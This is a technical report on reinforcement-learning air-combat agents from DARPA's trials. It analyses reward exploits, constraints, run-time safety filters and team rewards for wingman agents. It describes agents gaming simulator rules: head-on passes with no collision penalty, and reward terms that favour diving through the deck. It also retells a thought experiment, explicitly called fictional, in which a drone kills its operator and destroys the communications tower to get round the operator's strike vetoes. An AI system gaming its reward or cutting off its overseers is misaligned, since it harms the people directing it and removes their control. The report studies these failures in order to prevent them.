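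Replying to critics for Heron, Darcey agreed that Falco had a great advantage over the human and that people had oversold the result. He said the point was to show that the technology deserved to be taken seriously. This is a reasonable defence of the trials, but it leaves open whether the tactic is valuable. Javorsek's slides, *Air Combat Simulation and Training* (2021), went further and listed as "not debatable" that human pilots without AI assistance will lose to an adversary who has it, but five guns-only fights in a simulator can't settle that.

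Bell defended the tactic itself in Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, pointing out that something can frighten human pilots and still be effective. He argued that trust comes from a high rate of success, and that people eventually have to accept that the agent works because it was superior "in all the ways we tested it". But Heron's tests and Falco's training used the same simplified simulator, so more success there would be little evidence of how the agent would handle collisions or sensor error.

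Lockheed's team took the opposite position. Pope and colleagues believe their agent could be a trustworthy co-pilot or wingman where "self-preservation is paramount" and aggressive nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible. The agent usually gained the advantage if it survived the first exchange, but it also attacked head-on and lost its aircraft in 16 of the 20 fights with Heron. An agent that put survival first would have to avoid that exchange by turning away well before 800 feet. Lockheed's agent may be the better starting point for a cautious wingman, but the final did not show that it already was one.

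Falco's attack as flown in 2020 looks like an exploit in at least one respect, because it relied on passing very close to an opponent without penalty. It still seems plausible that an accurate and expendable aircraft should sometimes accept a head-on exchange. Whether a commander should want one depends on what the aircraft is worth.

### What the attack costs

Falco lost 4 of its 20 fights against Lockheed, so it survived 80 per cent of them. If it fought five such fights in a row, with the same chances each time, the probability that it would survive them all is

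0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

A commander who sent out three Falcos, each to fight five opponents as good as Lockheed's agent, should expect to get one back.

This estimate is rough because it is based on only 20 fights. The true loss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 44 per cent, so the chance of surviving five fights could be anywhere from about 74 down to 6 per cent. Lockheed's agent was also the strongest opponent Falco met in the knockout. The Center for Public Integrity reported that Falco had 213 kills and 16 losses against all the other agents. If exactly one aircraft was lost in each fight, Falco survived about 93 per cent of those fights, which implies a chance of about 70 per cent of surviving five.

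However, the calculation assumes that Falco starts every fight with full health. It often finished with very little, so it would do worse if it had to fight again immediately without repairs.

Comparing the head-on agent with a hypothetical, more cautious agent shows why the number of fights matters. The head-on agent wins 80 per cent of its fights and loses 20 per cent. The cautious agent wins 60 per cent, breaks away safely from 35 per cent and loses 5 per cent. Each aircraft keeps fighting until it has completed the planned number of fights or been destroyed.

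| Planned fights | Head-on agent: average kills | Head-on agent: chance of survival | Cautious agent: average kills | Cautious agent: chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 80% | 0.6 | 95% |
| 5 | 2.7 | 33% | 2.7 | 77% |
| 10 | 3.6 | 11% | 4.8 | 60% |

The head-on agent is more likely to get a kill in a single fight. Over five fights, the two agents make about the same number of kills, but the cautious agent is more than twice as likely to survive. Over ten, the cautious agent also makes more kills, because the head-on agent usually dies before completing them all. These numbers don't include the harm an enemy might do after the cautious agent lets it go, which could be serious if the enemy is heading for a tanker.

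Falco's own attitude to risk was close to even-handed. Bell told Sandboxx News that it gave equal emphasis to damaging the opponent and to minimising its own risk, and that if it saw a 51 per cent chance of a kill in a neutral merge, it would take it. To see what this implies, suppose that a pass always ends in either a kill or the loss of the agent's aircraft, and that declining it costs nothing. If a loss is c times as bad as a kill is good, the agent should take the pass when its chance of a kill is greater than

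c / (1 + c)

When a loss and a kill matter equally, c is 1 and the threshold is 50 per cent, just below the 51 per cent chance that Bell said Falco would accept. An agent that took five passes at 51 per cent would survive all five only about 3 per cent of the time.

A commander would choose c differently for different aircraft:

- **The aircraft is cheap and has one task.** If losing it is only a third as bad as the kill is good, c is 1/3 and the threshold is 25 per cent. Falco would be too cautious for this job.
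- **The leader needs it later.** Suppose that the aircraft is worth as much as one kill, and that it would probably make two more kills later in the mission. Losing it now costs three kills' worth, so the threshold rises to 75 per cent. An escort may have an even higher one, because its loss leaves the leader alone.
- **It has a pilot aboard.** If a commander considers the loss 19 times as bad as the kill is good, the threshold is 95 per cent. Many would refuse to put a number on it at all, and would accept a head-on pass only when the alternative was worse.

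The last case already applies to the F-16s that DARPA has converted for AI control, which still carry a pilot who can switch between human and AI control. An agent that took the same risks as Falco would endanger that pilot as well as the aircraft.

Bell said that Heron could adjust Falco to value its own safety more highly. EpiSci, another of the eight teams, later tested an agent in a real aircraft against a human pilot and limited it to behaviour useful for training beginners. "It wasn't kill-at-any-cost", an EpiSci vice president told The Batch. So developers can make an agent less aggressive before a flight. But Darcey told Overt Defense that Falco had no way to accept human input, so a leader could not have made it less aggressive during a flight.

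### Telling an exploit from a good tactic

To find out whether the head-on attack is an exploit, researchers would need to make the simulator more realistic, retrain the agents and see whether they still choose it. Testing the old agent in the new simulator isn't enough. Falco might do badly with noisy sensors because it hadn't trained with them, even if a head-on attack was still the best choice.

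Researchers could start with sensor error, and should vary random errors and delays separately because the two may have opposite effects. Random errors in the opponent's position should make the head-on attack less attractive, because the agent has only about two seconds to correct its aim, while an agent behind its opponent may have much longer. Delayed information could make the attack more attractive, because an opponent coming straight at the agent hardly moves across its view.

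A collision penalty is more important, and two versions are worth trying. In the first, a collision destroys both aircraft, and a winner that flies through its opponent's wreckage may be destroyed too. In the second, an agent loses the fight whenever it comes within 500 feet of its opponent. If retrained agents abandon the head-on attack in the first version, the attack probably depended on the simulator's lack of collisions. If they abandon it only in the second, it may be a good tactic in war that conflicts with the rules for practice.

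These two changes also need testing together, because testing each alone could wrongly suggest that neither matters. An agent with perfect information can pass 100 feet from its opponent every time without hitting it, so a penalty for actual collisions might hardly affect its behaviour. With position errors of 50 feet or more, the same pass becomes dangerous.

Researchers could also test the head-on attack by freezing Falco and training a new agent only to beat it. Lockheed's experience suggests that one possible counter is to avoid the first exchange and then use the better position that follows. If new agents easily learned this, the head-on attack would be a poor choice against any enemy who had studied it, however realistic the simulated gun. Banger tried something similar and failed, but had only one fight to make it work.

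Researchers could also make the agent fight several opponents in succession without repairs, and gradually raise the penalty for losing the aircraft. A commander would learn more from the penalty at which the agent stops accepting head-on passes than from a simple verdict on the tactic. If the agent stops as soon as the penalty for a loss slightly exceeds the reward for a kill, the attack suits only expendable aircraft. If it continues at ten times that penalty, the attack must be safer than Falco's record suggests.

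All of this requires a lot of computing. Each version of the simulator needs several training runs, because agents may learn a tactic in one run but not in another. Measuring a loss rate of about 20 per cent to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 fights, compared with the 20 in the final. Researchers could reduce the computing by trying out different observations, rewards and fight rules in simple simulated environments, such as those in Greco (2026), before moving to realistic flight physics. But the simple environments would have to include closing speed and the risk of collision, or the agents could learn the same attack for the same reason.

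## Making the agent keep the rules

Nothing in the trials' score stopped an agent from passing within 500 feet of its opponent. A designer can put the 500-foot rule in the reward, in the training procedure, or in separate software that checks the agent's commands in flight.

| Method | What the designer sets | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | A price for each breach | Only that breaches lower the agent's reward |
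| Constraint on training | An acceptable rate of breaches | An average rate within the limit, if training succeeds and the real fights resemble the training fights |
| Run-time safety filter | A boundary and an escape manoeuvre | No breaches, if the filter's model and data are accurate and the aircraft starts where the escape still works |

### The price of flying low

An agent will break a rule when doing so earns more reward than the penalty takes away. The penalty for flying low in Lockheed's selector, the policy that switched among its three flying policies, shows how this can happen. The following calculation is this report's own, based on the published equations, and Pope and colleagues did not report its result.

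The hard deck was at 1,000 feet, and the penalty began higher up to create a warning margin. At 1,100 feet it had almost reached its full size:

−4 × [1 − S(1,100, 1/20, 1,300)] ≈ −4

A hit earned the selector up to 5 per step. An agent at 1,100 feet with its opponent 1,500 feet ahead in its gun cone earned 5 for the hit and lost 4 for being in the margin, a net reward of 1 per step. If it stayed higher and pointed 30 degrees away from the opponent, it earned −0.17, so it gained by entering the margin to shoot.

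The gain was small, because the agent also incurred the penalty on the way down and back up. Two seconds in the margin, or 20 selector steps, brought a penalty of 80, while a kill from 1,500 feet took 1.7 seconds of steady aim and earned about 83. The risk was large by comparison. An aircraft descending at 500 feet per second would go from 1,100 feet to the hard deck in a fifth of a second, and the selector could make only two choices in that time.

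Lockheed's team had trained each flying policy to avoid the deck, and gave the selector its own deck penalty in case switching between policies brought the aircraft too low. A flying policy could earn at most 3.7 per step for a hit, less than the deck penalty of 4, but the selector had the same penalty and a larger reward for hits.

The penalty needed to stop the trade depends on what the agent would otherwise be doing.

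| What the agent would be doing above the margin | Reward per step | Penalty needed to deter a low shot |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing at the opponent from out of range | 0 | More than 5 |
| Pointing directly away, not under fire | −1 | More than 6 |
| Pointing directly away, under fire | −6 | More than 11 |

A penalty of 12 would therefore remove the incentive in all three cases, at least when comparing one step with another.

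A penalty of 1,000 could make the agent too cautious, because it can't control its height perfectly, especially in training, when it varies its actions on purpose. Suppose that following an opponent down to 2,000 feet brings ten steps of hits, worth 50, and a 1 per cent chance of spending ten steps in the margin. With a penalty of 12 per step, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 10 × 12 = 1.2, so the agent should follow. With a penalty of 1,000 per step, it is 100, so the agent should stay high. Any opponent could then escape by descending, as Banger tried to do in the fifth fight. Greco similarly warns that badly structured rewards produce agents that orbit safely or chase indecisively.

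Penalties can also be too weak even when they cover several kinds of unsafe behaviour. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a small drone to reach a moving target among obstacles. They penalised it for entering an obstacle's safety margin, for being within half a second of entering one, and for colliding. The drone still gave up safety for a higher return. The researchers acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped.

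Designers can avoid some of this tuning by making one reward depend on another. Sevgili, Cilan and colleagues (2026), in *An Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to pull a simulated jet trainer away from terrain. Hitting the ground carried a penalty of 250, as much as the agent could earn by flying perfectly. The agent also earned reward for level flight, but only when there was no terrain within ten seconds ahead, so it could not gain reward by risking a crash to stay level. They report that experts approved of the result, but give no crash rates. Lockheed could similarly have withheld the reward for hits below 1,300 feet, so that low shots earned nothing whatever the size of the penalty.

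### Asking what trades a reward would accept

Designers can look for bad trade-offs in a reward function before training an agent. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to published ones for self-driving cars. One check tests whether a reward function ranks two outcomes the way almost everyone would. The researchers compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination, and seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate gave the crash a higher reward.

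Another check measures how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. It adds a successful trip and finds the chance of success, p, at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for an outcome. The same equation, with a reward of zero for declining, gives the threshold for accepting a head-on pass, c / (1 + c). Even the strictest of the nine driving rewards would have allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17.

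The first of these checks also reveals a fault in Lockheed's selector reward, which can penalise the agent less for diving to the hard deck than for being shot down. This is again an original calculation. Suppose the agent is at 1,500 feet, flying directly away from an opponent 2,500 feet behind, which is aiming steadily at it. The agent loses 5 per step for hits and 1 for pointing away, so it loses 300 over the five seconds, or 50 steps, it takes to be shot down. If it instead dives at 500 feet per second, it reaches the hard deck in one second. It then loses about 60 for hits and pointing away and about 26 for flying low, a total of about 86.

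The published reward has no separate penalty for losing the fight, so an agent loses less than a third as much reward by diving through the hard deck as by being shot down. Both counted as losses in the trials, but an agent that keeps flying for those five seconds might escape. With a one-off penalty of more than about 214 for going below the hard deck, the agent would lose more reward by diving than by being shot down.

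Ending a fight early punishes an agent only if it would have earned more reward by continuing. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2026) describes a penalty of 1 for a near mid-air collision between drones, after which the simulator removes both aircraft. How strongly this deters an agent depends on the reward it could still have earned. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers at first responded to stalls only by ending the training flight. Many flights ended this way, but the agent did not learn to avoid stalls.

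Knox and colleagues also consider the objection that a realistic crash penalty would teach an unskilled agent never to drive. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. A dogfighting agent could likewise learn to fly and shoot before the penalty for near-collisions became large.

### Why fixing penalties one at a time can fail

Many designers work by trial and error. They train an agent, watch for bad behaviour, change the reward and train again. Lockheed's team did this, as did all eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their driving rewards.

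The method removes obvious faults, but the resulting reward may suit only the learning method and training time that the designers used while adjusting it. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer, which would give it more time to find faults that earlier agents missed.

Each new penalty also creates new trade-offs. A reward with eight terms has 28 pairs of terms to balance, and a ninth term adds eight more. In Lockheed's case, a larger reward for hits changed the effect of an unchanged deck penalty.

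Finally, a penalty may cover one way of doing harm but not others. Lockheed's penalty for getting too close, for example, did not apply to head-on passes.

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in May 2023 about a drone that earns points for destroying missile sites. Its operator sometimes forbids a strike, so the drone kills the operator. After its designers penalise it for killing the operator, the drone destroys the communications tower that carries the operator's orders.

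None of this happened. News outlets reported the story as a real simulation, but Hamilton then said he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment. The Air Force also denied running such a simulation. Although the story is not evidence of how real agents behave, it illustrates the problem with the fix. The new penalty discourages the agent from killing the operator, but a strike that the operator would have forbidden still earns points.

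A better reward function would give points only for strikes that the operator had approved. If it gave points for every strike that the operator had not forbidden, the drone could still score more by cutting the link to the operator.

### Setting a limit instead of a price

With a constraint, the designer decides how often the agent may break a rule, and training finds the price that achieves this. The standard framework is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each fight produces a cost as well as a reward. For the 500-foot bubble, the cost could be 1 if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other at any point, and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

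maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R is the average total reward and J_C is the average cost, which here is the share of fights with a breach. The designer chooses the limit, d, which might be 0.01, or one fight in a hundred.

One common method turns the problem into a single quantity to maximise:

J_R(π) − μ × (J_C(π) − d)

The number μ, called the Lagrange multiplier, sets how heavily a breach is penalised. Training raises μ when breaches are more common than the limit allows and lowers it, though never below zero, when they are rarer. If Lockheed had limited the time spent below 1,300 feet in this way, μ would have kept rising for as long as the selector flew low too often, and nobody would have had to recalculate it after increasing the reward for hits.

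The closest recent test involved planning air strikes, not dogfighting. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to choose one plan for a whole mission, including the route, weapons and timing, or to stand down. A mission broke the rules if it lost a crewed aircraft, brought one back short of fuel or sent one into closed airspace. At most 5 per cent of missions were allowed to break the rules.

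Bagci and colleagues gave each learning method 8,000 simulated training missions across five scenarios and trained three agents with each method. The table gives average results for the plans that the agents rated highest.

| Method | Missions that broke a rule | Missions that did not go through with the attack | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 44.2% | 0% | 0.686 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 0.4% | 26.7% | 0.581 |
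| Lagrange multiplier, with strike routes through closed airspace blocked | 6.8% | 20.0% | 0.570 |
| Only plans that a learned risk model accepted | 0.5% | 26.3% | 0.574 |
| Always standing down | 0% | 100% | 0.340 |

The unconstrained agents broke the rules mostly by entering closed airspace, which their reward had no term for. The constrained agents earned less reward, mainly because they often held back from attacking. When agents trained with the Lagrange multiplier attacked effectively, they earned only about 0.01 less than the unconstrained ones.

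A limit on the average rate of rule-breaking can hide frequent breaches in one scenario. One agent with blocked routes stayed within the limit by breaking a rule in only 3.9 per cent of its missions, but all the breaches came in one scenario, where the rate was 19.5 per cent. A dogfighting agent could similarly meet a 5 per cent limit while breaking the bubble in every head-on start, if those made up one fight in 20. A designer who cares about head-on starts should set a separate limit for them.

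The agent's top choice can also look safer than the policy as a whole. When Bagci and colleagues sampled plans according to the policy's probabilities, instead of always taking the top choice, the breach rate with the Lagrange multiplier rose from 0.4 to 5.8 per cent. With the risk model it was 0.6 per cent, because that method had removed the risky plans from the policy.

Constraints can also make agents too cautious. In two scenarios, the constrained agents usually held back even though safe and effective plans existed. Some unconstrained agents found such plans, after a period in which about two-thirds of their training missions in those scenarios broke a rule. Simulated breaches hurt nobody, so designers can allow many early in training and tighten the limit later.

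Showing that the finished agent meets the limit takes many fights. Bagci and colleagues note that 59 trials without a breach are needed to be 95 per cent confident that the breach rate is no more than 5 per cent. By the same calculation, a limit of 1 per cent requires 299 fights without a breach.

### Filtering the agent's commands

A run-time safety filter leaves the reward alone and changes the agent's commands when they would lead to a breach. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter that they flew on the X-62A in September 2024. It works in three steps:

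1. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft started an escape manoeuvre immediately. In these tests, the escape was a level turn through 180 degrees.
2. It finds how close the predicted path comes to any limit.
3. It blends the pilot's command with the command for the escape, giving the escape more weight as the margin shrinks.

The blend is

command sent = (1 − b) × pilot's command + b × escape command

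where b is close to 0 far from the limits and reaches 1 when there is no margin left. Singletary and colleagues give a mathematical proof that this keeps the aircraft within its limits, provided that it starts where the escape works and behaves as the model predicts.

In five flights, the filter passed all 14 tests of limits on height, g-force and position, even when the pilot tried to break those limits. The measured g-force went over its limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft did not respond exactly like the simplified model. The filter also began to act well before the aircraft reached the minimum height, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against the limit.

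A human flew these tests, although the filter could also supervise an AI agent. Singletary and colleagues leave collisions with other aircraft to future work. Preventing these is harder because the filter would have to allow for whatever the opponent might do. It would also have to interrupt a fast head-on pass before the agent had done much damage.

Tests on learned agents also show a loss in performance. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) trained an agent to hold a simulated F-16 at a set speed using only the throttle, and then added one of two filters. The simpler filter limited how fast the throttle could move. The other predicted the aircraft's speed and allowed for error in the prediction.

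The hardest test included sensor noise, delays and a sudden change in target speed. The agent had to stay within 2 per cent of the target for the last five seconds.

| Version | Runs that kept the rule in the hardest test | Time to settle at a new speed in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 12 of 20 | 2.3 seconds |
| With the simpler filter | 15 of 20 | 4.7 seconds |
| With the predicting filter | 19 of 20 | 6.3 seconds |

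The filters seem to have helped, but each had only 20 runs, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The predicting filter's guarantee was also weaker than its result suggests, because Beirami and Islam set its error margin to cover 70 per cent of one-step predictions and calibrated it in normal conditions rather than in the conditions of the hardest test.

A filter can also fail while it is in control. *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of drones flying among tree trunks, reports that a filter cut crashes from 27 to 9 in 36 missions. Seven of those nine crashes happened while the filter was flying the drone. The researchers had used the same missions to develop the filter, so it might do worse on other missions.

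Position errors are another weakness, because a filter can't keep aircraft 500 feet apart if it has the wrong position for one of them. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compares two ways of allowing for poor satellite positioning. In both, the software calculates the worst case consistent with the data. In one, it can then override the agent's action, while in the other it gives the agent the worst case as its observation and lets the agent choose how to respond.

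The 135-degree limit on gun attacks looks easier to filter, since software could block the trigger. But the agent might still fly straight at its opponent, obeying the wording of the rule while risking the collision it was meant to prevent.

An agent trained without a filter may keep starting manoeuvres that the filter then interrupts. Running the filter during training can reduce this. In *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, Rastgoftar (2026) does so for a simulated hypersonic vehicle, allowing the agent to take only actions the filter accepts, both during and after training.

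Training with a filter creates a different risk if someone later switches the filter off. The agent may never have learned to avoid the boundary, because the filter always kept it away. This matters for any rule that applies in peacetime but not in war.

### Peacetime rules and wartime rules

Some rules, such as the 500-foot bubble and the 135-degree limit, apply only in peacetime. To handle them, the Air Force could train one agent for exercises and another for war, or a single agent with rules that people can turn on or off.

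Two separate agents are simpler to specify, and each can learn the best tactics for its own rules. But exercises would teach pilots less about their wartime wingman, and the Air Force would have to train and test both agents. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that training in ACE can take years.

A single agent could receive the current rules as an input, as it could a description of the mission, with penalties or constraints that change to match. Knox and colleagues suggest a similar approach for cars, in which one agent would receive information about the local context instead of having a separate reward function for each place. Bagci and colleagues' planning agent already receives its safety limits as inputs, although the limits stayed the same throughout their experiments.

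The switch should probably set the minimum separation as a number, not just select peace or war. Even in peacetime, the minimum varies with the conditions, and senior officers can waive it. An agent trained with many different minimums could handle all of these cases. The same number could set the boundary for a run-time filter, so that the agent and the filter always followed the same rule.

This design needs its own tests. Engineers could repeat the same simulated fights with different minimum distances, checking that the agent's closest approach changes as intended and that its other behaviour, such as staying above the hard deck, does not get worse. Real exercises would cover only the peacetime settings. To test the other settings in flight, the Air Force could have the real aircraft fight a simulated opponent, so that a pass at 100 feet would endanger nobody.

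An agent mistakenly set to wartime limits might fly dangerously close to a human pilot in an exercise. One precaution would be to let the flight leader increase the minimum distance at any time, but require a senior officer's approval before take-off to reduce it. It should be impossible to switch off the rule against hitting another aircraft.

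## From a duel to a team: rewarding support for a leader

A rule that keeps an agent from hitting its opponent does not help a leader flying beside it. Most of a wingman's duties, such as holding formation and attacking only when told to, involve a second friendly aircraft, which the 2020 trials did not have. When two aircraft fly as a team, designers have to decide whose results to reward each agent for.

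An individual reward goes up only when the agent itself makes a kill and down only when it is destroyed. A team reward is the same for every agent on a side and is calculated from what the whole side achieved.

### Chase, stay or draw fire

Suppose a leader and a wingman are flying together when an enemy fighter turns away. A second enemy may be nearby. The wingman can chase the first enemy, stay with the leader, or fly out in front to draw the second enemy's fire. The probabilities below are hypothetical. A kill scores 1 and a loss scores −1.

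| Wingman's choice | Wingman gets a kill | Leader gets a kill | Wingman lost | Leader lost | Individual reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase | 50% | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Stay | 10% | 30% | 5% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Draw fire | 10% | 40% | 50% | 2% | −0.40 | −0.02 |

Chasing earns the wingman an individual reward of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while staying earns it only 0.05. An agent trained on this reward should learn to chase, because the reward ignores the leader's 40 per cent chance of being shot down. The team reward is (0.5 + 0.1) − (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.1 for chasing and 0.25 for staying, so an agent trained on it should learn to stay.

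The wingman stays only because of the odds of a kill. If chasing had a 70 per cent chance of a kill, the team reward for it would rise to 0.3 and the wingman would leave again. A human wingman has to hold position until the leader approves a change, however good the odds look. To get the same behaviour from an agent, a designer could penalise it for leaving without approval, which would require a simulated leader that sometimes approves and sometimes refuses.

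### Sacrifice, idling and credit

If the leader's aircraft has a pilot aboard and the wingman's does not, a designer will probably want the leader's loss to count for more. Suppose it subtracts 10 from the team reward instead of 1. The team reward is then −3.5 for chasing, −0.65 for staying and −0.2 for drawing fire, so the wingman should draw fire by flying out in front, where it has an even chance of being destroyed. Drawing fire becomes better than staying when the leader's loss counts about 4.4 times as much as the wingman's.

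A commander may want this from a cheap uncrewed aircraft. It would be a bad choice early in a long mission, when the leader will need the wingman again. A reward based on a single fight can't account for that later need.

A team reward can also produce what researchers call lazy agents, which learn to do very little. If the leader wins most fights alone, a wingman that keeps out of the way receives almost as much reward as one that helps, and it takes less risk.

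Laziness is one result of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out whose actions produced a shared outcome. In the example, the team reward from any one fight depends heavily on the leader's luck, which hides the effect of the wingman's choice. If kills and losses are independent, it takes about 16 fights of each kind for the individual rewards for chasing and staying to differ by two standard errors, and about 200 of each kind for the team rewards to do so. Every extra aircraft adds more noise to the team reward.

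One remedy is a difference reward, which compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done something standard:

D = G(wingman's actual choice) − G(wingman holds formation)

Here G is the team reward. For chasing, D averages 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15. A simulator can run both versions of the fight with the same random events, which cancels out much of the leader's luck. Running both roughly doubles the computing, and somebody still has to choose the standard behaviour.

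### ACE adds a partner and a missile

ACE moved to team fights soon after the trials. In February 2021, Johns Hopkins APL hosted the programme's first simulated contest with two friendly F-16s working together against one enemy. The agents had a gun for short range and a missile for targets further away. APL extended its simulator to cover fights of up to two against two and added what it called "safety considerations".

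The main new safety question was friendly fire. TWZ's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* quotes ACE's manager, Dan Javorsek, as saying that the new fights let DARPA assess "how the AI agents handle clear avenues of fire restrictions". These restrictions allow an aircraft to shoot only when no friendly aircraft is in the way. Javorsek called this exceedingly important in a confusing fight that includes a crewed fighter.

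Avoiding friendly fire is harder to learn with longer-range weapons. With the trials' instant gun, an agent would only have had to check whether a friend was in the cone at that moment. A missile takes time to arrive, and a friend who was clear at launch may turn into its path, so the agent has to predict its partner's movements as well as its opponent's. DARPA's 2021 account shows that the agency was looking for friendly fire, but gives no figures for how often the agents shot at each other.

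### A published reward for fighting in teams

Ardian Selmonaj and colleagues published the rewards for a team of simulated fighters in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Their simulator is much simpler than the one in the trials, because every aircraft flies at the same fixed height. It has two types of aircraft, one of which is faster and more agile and carries rockets. The other has no rockets, but its cannon has a range of 4.5 kilometres, compared with 2 kilometres for the first type.

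The agents work at two levels, a little like Lockheed's three flying policies and their selector. Each type of aircraft has a fight policy and an escape policy, which the researchers trained first and then froze. A commander policy then chooses whether each aircraft should escape or attack, and which of its two nearest opponents to attack. It updates these choices about once a second, or sooner after an important event such as the loss of an aircraft.

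| Event | Fight policy | Escape policy | Commander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying an opponent | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Being destroyed | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Destroying a friendly aircraft | −2 | −2 | No separate penalty |
| Leaving the combat area | −5 | −5 | −2 |

The commander can also gain or lose 0.1 for each order. For example, it gains 0.1 for ordering an attack on an opponent less than 5 kilometres away when the aircraft is pointing within 15 degrees of it.

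The fight policy's reward for a kill is

θ / 180 + (c_max − c_rem) / c_max

where θ is the angle in degrees between the opponent's nose and the agent, c_max is the ammunition at the start and c_rem is what remains. Directly behind the opponent, θ is 180 and the first term is 1. Directly in front, it is 0. A kill from behind is therefore worth 1 more than a head-on kill, a preference that neither the trials' score nor Lockheed's shooting policies had.

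The ammunition term seems to contain a mistake. Selmonaj and colleagues wanted it to encourage efficiency, but the printed formula rises as an agent uses ammunition, so a kill with the last round would earn the most reward. The formula can also fall to 0, below their stated range of 1 to 2. If they trained with the printed version, the agents had a reason to waste shots.

#### Two kills and a breach

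The researchers set the penalty for leaving the area at 5 so that an agent that destroyed two opponents and then hit the boundary would finish below zero. The two kills are worth at most 4, so the total is at most −1. If the penalty were 2, the total could be as high as +2, and an agent might learn to follow two opponents over the edge of the map. A real aircraft that did this might enter closed airspace or leave the leader it was meant to protect. The researchers also expected breaches to be rare and wanted the penalty for each to be large enough to affect learning.

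The rewards for destroying opponents can also outweigh the other penalties. An agent that destroys two opponents and is then shot down can finish with up to +2. In a two-against-two fight, an agent that destroys both opponents and its own leader can also finish with up to +2.

Even the boundary penalty works only if the rewards are simply added up. In training, the researchers discounted rewards by 5 per cent per step, with a step typically lasting a tenth of a second. If an agent makes two kills worth 2 each at the same moment and leaves the area half a second later, its discounted total is

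4 − 5 × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.13

which is slightly above zero. An agent that can make the kills without leaving still has good reason to stay inside, since it then keeps the whole 4. The reward fails only when the kills require the breach.

Discounting this steep also discourages a wingman from supporting its leader. At this rate, a kill three seconds away keeps about 21 per cent of its value, but a loss ten seconds away keeps only 0.6 per cent. If the wingman leaves and scores a kill after three seconds, and the leader is shot down after ten, losing the leader hardly counts, even under a team reward.

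#### What happened when the agents shared rewards

Selmonaj and colleagues compared their fight reward with one in which each agent also received half of its partners' rewards. The shared version did worst in test fights. With sharing, the agile aircraft earned more reward in training and the slower aircraft earned less, and the researchers suspected that sharing had produced lazy agents. They concluded that agents perform best when rewarded only for their own actions.

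That conclusion is about winning fights in which neither aircraft leads the other. The fights were scored by wins, losses and draws, so an agent that abandoned its partner and won did as well as one that stayed and won.

A half share may also have been too small to change much. In the earlier example, a wingman that received its own reward plus half of the leader's would get 0.25 for chasing and 0.15 for staying, so it would still leave. It would stay only if its share of the leader's reward were more than 0.7.

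The researchers also tried a heavier penalty for friendly fire, which subtracted 2 from the reward of both the shooter and the victim. Friendly kills became less common, but the agents fought more cautiously, so more fights ended in draws. Because the researchers judged the penalty by win rate, they kept the original reward, reasoning that accepting some risk of friendly fire can improve combat performance. If one of the aircraft had a pilot aboard, many commanders would choose the more cautious agents and accept the extra draws.

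The commander policy's reward does even less to discourage friendly fire, because it has no separate penalty for friendly kills. The commander can't change how the fight policy flies, but it can send two aircraft after the same opponent, which makes them more likely to cross each other's line of fire.

#### How well the commander did

The commander directed three aircraft against three opponents. The opponents also had trained policies, but they chose at random whether to fight or escape, and fought about three-quarters of the time. Each row covers 1,000 fights.

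| Version of the commander | Won | Lost | Drew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 63.7% | 16.2% | 20.1% |
| Without the 0.1 rewards for orders | 55.9% | 20.2% | 23.9% |
| Can order an attack but not choose the target | 53.5% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Considers three opponents instead of two | 48.2% | 26.3% | 25.5% |

Choosing the target added about 10 percentage points to the win rate, far more than chance would explain over this many fights. But the commander only beat random orders, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do against a competent opponent. Giving it more information and more choices made it worse, probably because its task became harder to learn.

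The fight policies transferred to larger fights better than might be expected. The researchers trained them in two-against-two fights, and the policies kept roughly the same share of wins against an earlier version of themselves in fights of up to five against five.

Head-on exchanges remained a weakness. When the researchers compared ways of training a team, most of the best method's few losses came when an agent and its opponent pointed at each other and fired at the same time. The bonus for shooting from behind had not kept agents out of these exchanges, perhaps because they earned it only after a kill.

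In one version of the escape policy, the agent gained 0.1 for every step it spent more than 13 kilometres from its opponents. Twenty steps, or about two seconds, were enough to offset the penalty for being destroyed. Agents with this reward survived for slightly less time than agents that received only penalties. When the researchers also required high speed for the bonus, the agents flew out of the area more often.

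### Drone wingmen in 2026

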